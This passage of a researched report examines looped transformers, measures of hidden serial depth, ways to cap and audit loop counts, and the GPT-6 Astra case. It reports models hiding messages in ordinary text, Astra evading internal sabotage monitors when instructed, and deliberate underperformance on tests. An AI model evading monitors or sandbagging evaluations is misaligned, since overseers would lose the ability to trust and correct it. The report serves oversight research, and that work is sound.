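| between tokens, hidden | vectors of activations | hidden steps |
| between tokens, written | text | tokens per answer |
| between sessions or agents | notes or stored activations | calls to the model |

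COCONUT, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, uses the second kind of loop. After each run through its layers, the model feeds its last hidden vector back into the first layer as the next input, instead of choosing a word. Each step applies every layer only once, so a rule of one pass per token might allow it. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that after 1,000 steps, the chain of hidden computation is 1,000 times as long as a single run.

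A looped block can create a similar channel through its cache of results from earlier tokens. Normally, each pass on a new token reads what the same-numbered pass stored for earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues also describe a version of Huginn that saves memory by making different passes share cache slots. If a model makes ten passes per token but has only five slots, the sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored, and the first pass on the next token reads the sixth pass's result from the previous token. A chain of hidden computation can therefore grow by about five passes with every token. After 1,000 tokens it could be about 5,000 passes long, although no token received more than ten.

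A transformer can be universal by generating text, without any hidden loop. Li and Wang's construction, described earlier, applies a single layer once per token, and its tokens record the steps of a queue machine. A cap of one pass per token would therefore not limit it.

A cap on tokens per answer would stop that machine only if nothing carries over to the next answer. An agent, meaning an AI system that works through a task over many calls to a model, can save its progress in a file when it reaches the cap and continue in a new call. It can spread a million steps over 1,000 calls of 1,000 steps each.

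Limiting the context window leaves a similar gap. Zhou and Lu cite a proof that a model keeping its whole history in a context of polynomial length can solve only problems in P. They also describe systems that erase or summarise old text as they go, so the window has to hold only the program's working memory, however long the program runs.

A cap on written tokens alone would let a looped block run a whole program before producing its first token.

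### Trading written tokens for hidden passes

Zhou and Lu prove that passes can replace written tokens at a fixed rate. They start from a transformer that simulates a Turing machine by writing tokens. Suppose the machine takes $t$ steps and uses $s$ cells of tape. If the transformer applies its block $L$ times for each token, it needs a window of order $s/L$ tokens and writes a total of

$$O\left(\frac{t \cdot s^{1/k}}{L}\right)$$

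tokens. Here $k$ is a whole number fixed in advance. A larger $k$ means more attention heads but fewer tokens for each step of the machine. Both the window and the number of tokens are $L$ times smaller than without the loop. The number of trained weights doesn't depend on $L$ or on the length of the input.

Like Li and Wang's construction, this one keeps the machine's memory in queues. With a queue of seven symbols, the transformer needs, at every step, the symbol it added six steps earlier. If each token covers one step, that symbol is six tokens back, so the window has to span seven tokens. With three passes per token, each token covers three steps, so the symbol is two tokens back and a window of three is enough.

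The symbol also has to be in the right part of the cache, because the second pass on a new token can read only what the second pass on earlier tokens stored. Each token gets three passes and six is a multiple of three, so the step six back always falls on the same pass. Zhou and Lu choose all their queue lengths so that this holds. The output would show the machine's state at steps 6, 9 and 12, but not at steps 7 and 8.

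For a larger example, take a tape of 10,000 cells and $k = 2$. If we ignore constant factors, the costs are:

| | 1 pass per token | 100 passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per step of the machine | 100 | 1 |
| Window, in tokens | 10,000 | 100 |
| Runs of the block per step of the machine | 100 | 100 |
| Entries in the cache | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The loop moves sequential work and memory out of the text without reducing either, which is why Zhou and Lu call the loop count an "exchange rate" between written and hidden computation. The theorem limits this exchange by requiring $L$ to grow no faster than $s^{1/k}$, which is about 100 in this example.

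A budget could therefore count every run of the block, which is the number of passes per token multiplied by the number of tokens. A cap on that total would limit how long a program could run, however the work was split between tokens and passes. But it would treat 100 written tokens with one pass each the same as one token with 100 passes, although the second leaves far less to read. A budget meant to keep reasoning visible also needs to limit how much hidden work can happen between readable steps.

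The theorem assumes that the input is already in the cache, and the network was not trained. The written tokens stand for the machine's internal conditions, so even the version with one pass per token doesn't produce reasoning in ordinary language.

Zhou and Lu suggest some lessons for real models, which they label as conjectures without experimental support. One is that the length of a model's written reasoning may be a poor measure of how much sequential computation it did. Another is that large loop counts may be hard to learn, because next-token training gives no direct feedback on the hidden intermediate steps. They also suggest treating the loop count as an explicit budget for hidden computation.

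### Why written text may count differently

One reason to count written steps less strictly is that a token carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The hidden state it comes from contains thousands of numbers, as the essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out. At 16 bits each, 4,000 numbers amount to 64,000 bits. A model that has to write a token before continuing therefore can't send most of what it has just computed back to its first layers through that token.

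A narrow channel can still be unreadable. In a method called abstract chain of thought, a model reasons in invented tokens that have no particular relation to human language. Each token carries only a few bits, but a person reading them would learn almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues put more weight on how models learn to use words. A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, so a word in its reasoning should mean roughly what it would mean to a person. Later training that rewards correct answers can push the model to use words differently. They think this later training still has a weak effect compared with the original training, but that much more of it could make the reasoning less readable.

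They cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor. But they note that a transformer can in principle hide messages in normal-looking text, and they expect fine-tuning a model to do so would eventually work.

Paraphrasing is a partial check on whether a model relies only on the ordinary meaning of its reasoning. If it does, it should perform just as well when someone rewords the text. Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording can moderately reduce performance in models that haven't trained for it. This doesn't prove that the original text contained a hidden code, because rewording can also remove useful expressions of doubt or produce a style the model isn't used to.

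Readable steps don't always explain the reasoning, either. If one step gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader can tell that the answer changed but not why. So the case for counting text less strictly is strongest when the model writes out its reasons as well as its results.

### Opaque serial depth

To measure how much sequential work a model can do unseen, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation with no human-readable intermediate step. They treat everything the system does in answering a prompt as one large circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. They then mark the readable points, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens, and look for the longest path from one marked point to the next.

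The same function can have many circuits, so they use the shallowest:

$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge lookup table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow.

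Sums account for much of the depth. A gate can add only two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two levels of gates and adding 1,024 takes ten. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer has depth 2, for a multiplication and a ReLU. The second has depth 4, because it also has to add four numbers, and the output has depth 3.

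Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is too difficult, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

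The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Context length has little effect on the bound. For the smallest model, the bound is $4{,}370 + 8 \log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, so doubling the text adds 8.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that estimates depth in seconds, though its bounds are about 28 per cent higher than those they worked out by hand. It gave 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters and 28 layers, compared with 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B. The larger model uses only some of its parameters for each token and had a shorter context, but the comparison still shows that parameter count can be a poor predictor of sequential depth.

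Hidden loops change the figures much more. If a model feeds back hidden vectors that people can't read, instead of tokens, its depth grows in proportion to the number of hidden steps. If it stores activations in a permanent memory, no bound based on its layers, width and context length holds. The model can read a stored result, work on it and write it back any number of times, so a bound would also need to limit the number of calls or writes.

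### A fixed rule for what is readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user choose the readable points. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a fixed rule for choosing them and call the resulting measure NLS depth. Redwood Research published an earlier version on its blog in September 2026.

An output counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code, images or audio. Developers also must not have added symbols without a human meaning, or changed the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data. Without the last condition, a model could encode its activations as English words and decode them at the next step, and its output would still count as readable.

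Training must not backpropagate from later steps into the tokens either, because that would push them towards whatever is useful to the next layer, even if it no longer matched their ordinary meaning.

This rule lets a company calculate NLS depth from a model's design and training plan, before training it. But the rule ignores the text the model produces, so every token still counts as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning makes the chain of thought impossible to follow. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback because they want a number that companies can use when deciding what to train.

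The two groups disagree about some designs, such as token superposition, in which the model passes on a weighted mixture of several possible words instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as readable, while Sheffield and colleagues would not. For a model that takes 1,000 such steps, their depth figures would differ by a factor of about 1,000.

The two measures also count gates differently. In NLS depth, any function of two 32-bit numbers is one gate, so a single gate can do several simple operations in a row. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490. Most of the gap comes from the model's normalising steps, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count one after another and Sheffield and colleagues run alongside other work or postpone. A legal limit of 5,000 would therefore mean very different things depending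 on how depth was defined and how the bound was worked out.

### Working out the depth of a loop

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx \text{layers} \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{sequence length} \rceil + 17\big)$$

The brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the sums inside each layer. Three of these sums run over the model's width, and one runs over the feed-forward part, which the formula assumes is four times as wide. Another runs over all the tokens that attention covers. The 17 includes a sum over the 128 entries of an attention head and various smaller operations.

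Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth of one pass is

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160.$$

A looped transformer's total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of passes. The table also includes a small SUBLEQ block with nine layers, a width of 64 and 1,024 positions. It runs one instruction per pass.

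| System | Depth of one pass | Passes | Total depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-layer model | 5,160 | 1 | 5,160 |
| 60-layer model | 5,160 | 2 | 10,320 |
| 60-layer model | 5,160 | 32 | 165,120 |
| SUBLEQ block | 459 | 10,000 | 4,590,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought whose NLS depth exceeds 17,000. The 60-layer model could make three passes and stay below that figure, but a fourth would bring it to 20,640. A second pass immediately doubles depth, whereas they estimate that ordinary transformers would take three or four years to double it if current trends continued.

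On a single pass, the SUBLEQ block has less than a tenth of the depth of the 60-layer model, but its depth exceeds 17,000 after 38 instructions. The block's figures are rough because the formula assumes attention heads wider than the whole block. The width used for them is also too small for the design by Giannou and colleagues, which needs 105 rows for 1,024 positions and eight-bit integers. With 105 rows, the formula gives a depth of 495 per pass and 4.95 million after 10,000 instructions.

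These totals are also upper bounds. Multiplying 6 by 700 through repeated addition takes 1,401 passes, but a much shallower circuit can multiply two numbers directly. Particular programs have shortcuts like this, but there is probably none that works for every program a block can accept, for the same reason theorists doubt that circuits of every depth can be evaluated quickly in parallel.

A state can be easy to read even when the depth is large. NLS depth counts every pass of the SUBLEQ machine as opaque, even though the integers in its memory are readable, because the machine didn't learn them by imitating human material.

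*13 Arguments* uses a different unit, taken from the researcher Fabien Roger. It counts "heavy" sequential operations, such as matrix multiplications, between readable steps. Each layer has about five, so a 94-layer model performs about 470 in one run. Roger's limit for today's text-based reasoning is 100,000 of these operations, which the essay lowers to 10,000.

On this count, one pass through the 60-layer model takes 300 operations, so the stricter limit would allow 33 passes and the looser one 333. But 33 passes have an NLS depth of 170,280, ten times the highest figure for an open model, which is about 17,000. Roger's limit marks the point at which he would say AI had moved to a different way of reasoning, and it wasn't meant as a safety threshold. The 17,000 only reflects what developers have built so far.

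### Where NLS depth gives misleading answers

NLS depth can make trivial arithmetic look like deep reasoning. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each layer runs an iterative normalising procedure twice. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no trained weights, so it can't do significant reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might give less weight to steps that involve little computation.

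That correction could cause a problem for small looped machines, because a pass through the SUBLEQ block also involves little computation by the standards of a large language model, yet 10,000 passes can run a substantial program. The normalising procedure operates on only 16 numbers, whereas the SUBLEQ state has tens of thousands and can store a program. A measure that discounted steps that involve little computation would also need to account for the size of the state.

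Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. Some of its layers update a running memory as they read the text, which gives it more depth than an ordinary transformer of similar size. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less concerning than if the same depth came from extra layers.

Depth also leaves out parallel work. If 100 agents exchange hidden vectors, they can do far more unreadable computation than one agent, but the longest chain may hardly grow. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that we also measure the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text. Redwood Research, in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), also asks companies to disclose this kind of communication separately.

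Written notes don't add to NLS depth. If an agent makes 1,000 calls to a model and each call reads the text the previous call saved, the depth is the same as for a single call. The system can still run any program if its notes can grow and the calls can continue. A limit on NLS depth therefore restricts how much sequential work a system can do without writing something down, but not how much it can do in total. To restrict the total, a budget would also have to count tokens and calls.

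### One model with two very different depths

DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google, shows how much depends on which steps count as readable. Most language models write one token at a time, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Each step passes the next one the current tokens and a vector for every position. The vector blends the embeddings of all the tokens that could go there, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

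In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth with and without assuming that people can read what passes between steps. They compared it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model whose design DiffusionGemma adapts.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate steps readable | 23,571 |
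| DiffusionGemma, intermediate steps unreadable | 608,016 |

The depth is either 1.1 times or 28.6 times that of the ordinary model. The highest figure assumes all 48 steps, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce it to between about 150,000 and 200,000. (These are bounds from the automatic program for texts of 256,000 tokens, so they aren't comparable with Redwood's 17,000.)

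Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors to find out which assumption was better. At each position, they kept only the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens, or of the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. Scores on tests of coding, maths and science stayed about the same. The tokens above 3 per cent were mostly guesses at the final text, either for the same position or for one nearby. Many of the top eight were harder to interpret, probably because the model often already gave its first choice nearly all the probability, so the other seven hardly mattered.

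Engels and colleagues also found that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, but they still regard its reasoning as harder to reconstruct, because any token in the block can change at any step and later words can influence earlier ones. They warn that the results depend on how Google designed and trained this model, and that extensive training based only on final answers could make the vectors much less readable.

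Despite these experiments, Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because its vectors don't satisfy their rule. They doubt that methods for reading hidden states can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expect those methods to work less well on larger models. Under a cap of 50,000 on opaque serial depth, regulators would allow DiffusionGemma if they accepted the experimental evidence, but would forbid its normal 12 to 16 steps if they applied Redwood's rule for readable outputs.

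## How a limit on iterations could be set and enforced

Limiting iterations requires someone to choose a maximum number of passes and make sure the system stops there. The theory of looped transformers gives no threshold between safe and unsafe loop counts, so the number needs another basis. It could be based on the depth of earlier models, tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the effort needed to analyse the network, or the point where extra passes stop helping.

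### Choosing the number

The simplest limit is parity, which allows a new model no more hidden depth than earlier models had. People have years of experience with models of that depth and know that such models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems. The highest NLS depth among open models with a written chain of thought is about 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A parity limit would therefore lie between 17,000 and 34,000, or three to six passes for the 60-layer model in the previous section.

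Parity needs a fixed baseline, because if each generation may be twice as deep as the last, the fifth new generation can be 32 times as deep as the original.

Critics also doubt that today's depth is low enough to guarantee anything. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked specialists in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. They told him that a depth limit has to be very low to achieve much, and he calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". If he means layers, as the article assumes, today's models are already close to that range. The case for parity therefore rests on the observation that models of this depth have not done long hidden reasoning, rather than on a proof that they can't.

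Testing a model without its written reasoning measures the worrying ability more directly. Testers make the model answer at once and find its time horizon, which is the length of the longest task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. According to the same article, experiments on open models suggest that this horizon doubles when the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. If extra passes worked as well as extra layers, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, because $1.3^{2.6} \approx 2$ and $2^{2.6} \approx 6$, so a modest change in depth could greatly change hidden ability. But the article's author has limited confidence in the 1.3 figure, because the experiments had several confounders, and expects passes to add less than new layers do.

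The limit would also depend on which ability the testers chose. The article cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one sabotage benchmark.

Models also get better at answering without written reasoning because they improve in general. Redwood Research therefore suggests comparing two scores, one for overall capability and one for capability without a chain of thought. If a new architecture raises the second score much more than past trends would predict from the first, it has probably increased hidden reasoning in particular. Testers would first fine-tune the model on similar tasks, so that it doesn't do badly just because it has had little training in answering immediately.

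These tests need a finished model, but a company can calculate depth before training starts. A model might also underperform on them on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. In the online debate *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant argues that relying only on tests of monitorability would overestimate safety, and suggests a commitment that also covers architecture. A company could apply a depth limit when it designs a model, then use the tests to check whether the limit was too generous.

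A regulator could instead allow only as many passes as someone can analyse, but that number depends on the kind of analysis. Requiring only a record of what happened would allow a great many passes, because the records take little storage. If the 60-layer model has a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, its state takes up 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry, so saving the state after each of 32 passes takes about 69 gigabytes. Requiring a proof about every possible input would allow no passes, because current tools can't produce one for even a single pass of a large language model. More passes also don't always make a proof harder, since an invariant that holds for one pass covers any number of passes.

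A limit at the point where extra passes stop helping, about four passes for Ouro, would burden developers the least. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the overall burden on a developer of keeping a model monitorable the "monitorability tax". The size of this tax determines whether voluntary agreements are enough or laws and treaties are needed. A limit at that point would impose almost no tax, but it would also forbid almost nothing that a developer would want to do.

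That point isn't fixed, either. It moved when Huginn's prompt contained more worked examples and when the Rule 30 models received one small change to their update. Even when a benchmark score stays flat, extra passes could help with something the benchmark doesn't test, such as hidden planning.

Parity is the easiest of these limits to apply now, because it needs only a baseline and an agreed way of counting.

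### Maximum and typical use

If the concern is that a model could work out a harmful plan without writing it down, the limit has to apply to the maximum number of passes per token, because a few tokens with many passes might be enough. Suppose a model makes two passes for 99 per cent of its tokens and 64 for the rest. Its average is 2.62 passes, which would satisfy a limit of three on the average. But in an answer of 10,000 tokens, about 100 would each get 64 passes.

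Redwood Research also considers the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure. It adds that the rough distribution of depth would be informative, as would the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and still perform well. For example, a model might never run more than two passes today but work well at 64. Its maximum in use would be two and its feasible maximum at least 64, and a limit on current use would not change the feasible maximum.

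The number of iterations a model typically uses still matters for monitoring. If few tokens use many iterations, a company can save the intermediate states for those tokens and examine them more closely.

### Fixed counts and outside counters

A developer can build the number of passes into the program that runs the model. Many neural network compilers record the operations of a sample run, so a loop of four passes becomes four consecutive copies of the block, all using the same stored weights. The compiled network has no loop, so nobody can request a fifth pass without recompiling the model.

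Compiling the network with a fixed number of passes limits iteration only if callers can't access its internal state. If the network returns its final state and accepts a starting state, a caller can join two four-pass runs into one eight-pass run. The compiled network also doesn't limit how many tokens the model writes or how often an agent calls the model.

A counter in the surrounding software is more flexible. Before each pass, the software adds 1 to the count and stops if the total exceeds the limit. It can allow a different number of passes for each token, up to a maximum, and it can keep a running total over a whole task. The model must not be able to change the counter, so an agent with access to the software that runs it would need to be blocked from the part that contains the counter.

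The designer also has to decide what happens when the model reaches the limit. Huginn can predict a token from the state after any pass, so stopping early gives a usable but worse answer. If a SUBLEQ machine stops early, the memory cell for the answer contains an ordinary-looking number that may be wrong, so the software should report that the program hasn't finished.

A developer could train a model so that extra passes don't help, instead of forbidding them. Ouro's scores, for example, fall after about four passes, so a user gains nothing by raising the setting further. A loop that settles to a fixed point has a similar effect, since later passes hardly change the state. But neither was designed as a safeguard, and further training might make extra passes useful. A developer who relied on this approach would have to try fine-tuning the model for more passes and then test it.

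### Stopping rules that the model learns

Some looped models decide for themselves when to stop, which saves computation on easy tokens. Alex Graves introduced a method called adaptive computation time in 2016, and Dehghani and colleagues used it in their looped transformer. After each pass $i$, a small part of the network computes a halting score $h_i$ between 0 and 1. The loop stops after the first pass $N$ at which the scores add up to nearly 1:

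$$N = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \ge 1-\varepsilon\Big\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant such as 0.01. If the scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, their running totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, so the loop stops after three passes. The output is a weighted average of the three states, with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The last weight is 0.5 rather than 0.6 so that the weights sum to 1. Training adds a penalty for extra passes, so the network learns to continue only when the improvement outweighs the penalty.

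After each pass, Ouro's exit gate estimates the probability of stopping there, given that the model hasn't stopped already. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 for the first three passes. The probability of having stopped is then 0.1 after the first pass, $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ after the second, and $0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.91$ after the third. The model stops when this probability reaches a threshold that the user sets, so a threshold of 0.9 gives three passes. Lowering the threshold makes the model stop sooner.

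Huginn can use a simpler test that it doesn't have to learn. It stops when another pass barely changes its prediction for the next token.

None of these rules sets an upper limit, because each depends on numbers that the network computes. If every halting score is 0.001, adaptive computation time takes 990 passes to reach 0.99. If the scores are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their sum never exceeds 1/2, and the loop never stops. Huginn's test also never stops the loop if the prediction keeps changing. The penalty during training doesn't set a limit either, because a network will still use more passes whenever they reduce its errors enough to outweigh the penalty.

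A developer can get both the savings and a guarantee by adding an outside maximum:

$$\text{passes} = \min(N_{\text{learned}},\, T_{\max})$$

Dehghani and colleagues do this. The learned rule then affects only the typical number of passes, while $T_{\max}$ sets the most that can happen.

### Bounded loops, eBPF and gas

Programmers have long had to run code that might never finish, and their solutions show what a limit on passes can achieve.

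One solution is a language in which endless loops are impossible. In 1967 Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie described a language called LOOP, where a program has to fix the number of repetitions before it enters a loop and can't change that number from inside. Every LOOP program therefore finishes, but it may take an absurdly long time:

```
y = 1
repeat x times:
    repeat y times:
        y = y + 1
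```

The inner loop doubles $y$ by adding 1 to it as many times as its value on entry. After $x$ rounds of the outer loop, $y$ is $2^x$. For $x = 100$, the program performs more than $10^{30}$ additions. So requiring a looped transformer to fix its loop count in advance would guarantee that it stops, but would be of little practical use without a maximum count.

Linux's eBPF feature lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an endless loop could freeze the whole machine. Before a program runs, a verifier goes through the paths it could take, tracking the possible values of each variable, and rejects the program if it can't establish that every path is safe and ends. The verifier originally rejected all loops. Since 2019 it has accepted loops that it can follow to the end, as long as it processes no more than a million instructions in total.

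This limit applies to the work of checking a program, so it is a real example of a limit set by the amount of analysis required. The verifier also rejects some harmless programs because it can't analyze them, and programmers have to rewrite them in a simpler form. This is practical for eBPF because people write the programs and each instruction has a known meaning, but a developer can't easily rewrite a trained block to pass a verifier.

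An eBPF program can also end by handing over to another program. Checking each program separately wouldn't prevent an endless chain, so the kernel also counts the handovers and allows no more than 33. The same problem arises when an agent calls a model repeatedly and each call stays within its own limit.

Ethereum, a blockchain whose programs run on thousands of computers, allows unrestricted loops but charges for every operation in a unit called gas. An addition costs 3 units, a multiplication costs 5, and storing a new value permanently costs at least 20,000. The sender of a transaction sets a maximum amount of gas. If the gas runs out, the computers stop the program and undo its changes, but the sender still pays. When one program calls another, both draw on the same supply, so splitting work between programs doesn't avoid the limit.

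The gas charged for an operation has to match the work it causes. In 2016 attackers slowed Ethereum by repeating an operation that used far too little gas for the work it caused, and the developers raised its charge from 20 to 700 gas. A badly chosen unit for an iteration budget would similarly encourage developers to shift work into whatever the budget undercounted.

As the previous section noted, a plain total treats 100 written tokens with one pass each the same as one token with 100 passes. A budget could also distinguish these cases by counting a token with $L$ passes as $L^2$ units, so the first would use 100 units and the second 10,000. It would still need a maximum for each token, since a large enough budget could allow any depth.

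Like a limit on each answer, gas doesn't limit a program's total computation, because stored values remain after a transaction ends and the program can continue in the next one for as long as someone pays. But the limit on each transaction is very hard to cheat, because many independent computers repeat the calculation and reject a result that doesn't match their own. If an AI model runs only on the company's servers, nobody outside the company can repeat its calculations.

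### GPT-6 Astra

The public knows very little about how many passes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes. *The Information* reported on 1 September 2026 that the model loops, and according to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Jakub Pachocki didn't deny the looping, and when Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to his statement about depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

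Neither OpenAI's *Safety overview* nor the description of training in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions loops or depth. One outside guess is three or four loops (*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*).

Pachocki's defence was that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't convert this claim into a figure or check it. He also described the depth of "present frontier models" without saying whether Astra could run at a higher setting.

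The blog Astral Codex Ten explains why parity might be enough. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, the concern is whether the model can go through 1,000 layers before it has to write something down. This argument is the same however many of those layers share weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher quoted earlier, pointed out that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether the model would perform better with many more passes, perhaps after a tiny amount of fine-tuning, whether it had made an unusually large jump in hidden reasoning, and whether its design would make it natural to increase depth greatly in a future model.

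The argument about equal depth doesn't settle these questions, because it compares two models only at their current settings. *How concerned should we be* accepts the argument for models with the same maximum depth but still considers looped models more worrying. Making an ordinary model deeper makes training slower and more expensive, and its depth can't be increased afterwards. A developer could train a looped model cheaply with few passes and then raise the number, as Huginn's runs at 64 passes suggest.

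Developers will probably keep the number of passes low for now, partly for economic reasons. Each extra pass uses computation that could have generated more written tokens, so a fixed budget has some best balance between the two. Astral Codex Ten supposes that OpenAI found that balance at two to four passes. It adds that models learn to reason in writing partly by reading how people reason, and have no similar examples of long hidden reasoning to learn from. A better training method could change the balance, though.

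Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning, with "thoughtful technical specifications".

Two days after the first report, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was in fact harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely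 from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It also says that it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

OpenAI's account of the decline, in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), gives three reasons, none of which is looping. Models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, and this supervision puts pressure on the reasoning too. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They have also become much more capable without written reasoning, which Pachocki links to better pretraining.

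Extra depth could contribute to the third of these, since a deeper model can also do more before it writes anything. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. OpenAI could repeat the tests with Astra running fewer passes, although a model may work badly with a number of passes it wasn't trained for. It would be better to compare two models trained the same way except for the number of passes.

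If Pachocki's figure is right, a model that stayed within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth still became substantially harder to monitor, so rough parity in depth may not be enough to keep models monitorable. Either a factor of two is too much, or monitorability can decline in other ways that a depth limit doesn't prevent.

### What auditors could inspect

Redwood Research wants companies to report depth regularly and have outsiders verify the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Otherwise, a company could develop a very deep model in private and disclose it only at release, after it had already paid for the work. Each report would give the greatest depth among models in significant use and the depth of the most widely used ones.

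Companies could keep most of their designs secret by giving a model's depth as a multiple of some open model's, calculated by the same published method. For instance, "twice the depth of Gemma 3 27B" would be much easier to check than a comparison with GPT-4. Redwood Research suggests that auditors might not need to see the architecture if they could interview employees and employees had a way to tell them about false statements.

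Such interviews would catch a false report only if someone who knew the truth spoke up. Auditors with more access could read the code that runs the model, find the maximum number of passes it sets, and compare that with logs of how many passes each token received. They could also check the range of passes used in training, since a model trained on up to 64 passes can probably use more than two, even if it is limited to two once deployed.

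To test for Greenblatt's dial, auditors could run the model at its normal setting and then at two, four and eight times as many passes, before and after a little fine-tuning. If hidden ability rose sharply with more passes, results at the normal setting would be a poor guide to the risk. If it stayed flat or fell, as it did for Ouro, the dial would be less worrying.

Other disclosures would cover the effects of a model's settings rather than the settings themselves. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how natural and faithful a model's written reasoning is and how well monitoring works. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. These indicators could show that a model had become harder to monitor, but not whether it had stayed within a limit on passes.

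### What timing and compute records could show

Timing can sometimes put an upper limit on the number of passes, even without access to the model. Suppose a looped block has 100 gigabytes of weights and the hardware can read 20 terabytes per second from memory. If the hardware has to read the weights again for each pass, a pass takes at least 5 milliseconds. A model that produces a token every 12 milliseconds can then make at most two passes per token.

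This calculation works only if the auditor knows the hardware and how the company uses it. A small block might stay in faster memory on the chip. Some systems have a small model guess several tokens ahead and a large model check them all together, so tokens arrive faster than the large model makes passes. The parallel design in *LoopCoder-v2* runs several loops at once. Slow answers are weak evidence, because a busy server might cause the delay.

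Records of total computation are harder to distort with delays, but they give only the average number of passes per token. Each pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, so a block with 100 billion active weights needs about $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations to run one pass on a billion tokens. If the records show $8 \times 10^{20}$, the average was about four passes, assuming the token count is right. The company might have used four passes on every token, or one pass on most tokens and hundreds on a few. Only a log of the passes used on each token can distinguish these cases, so compute records are better for checking whether such a log is plausible than for enforcing a maximum.

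### Rules that already exist

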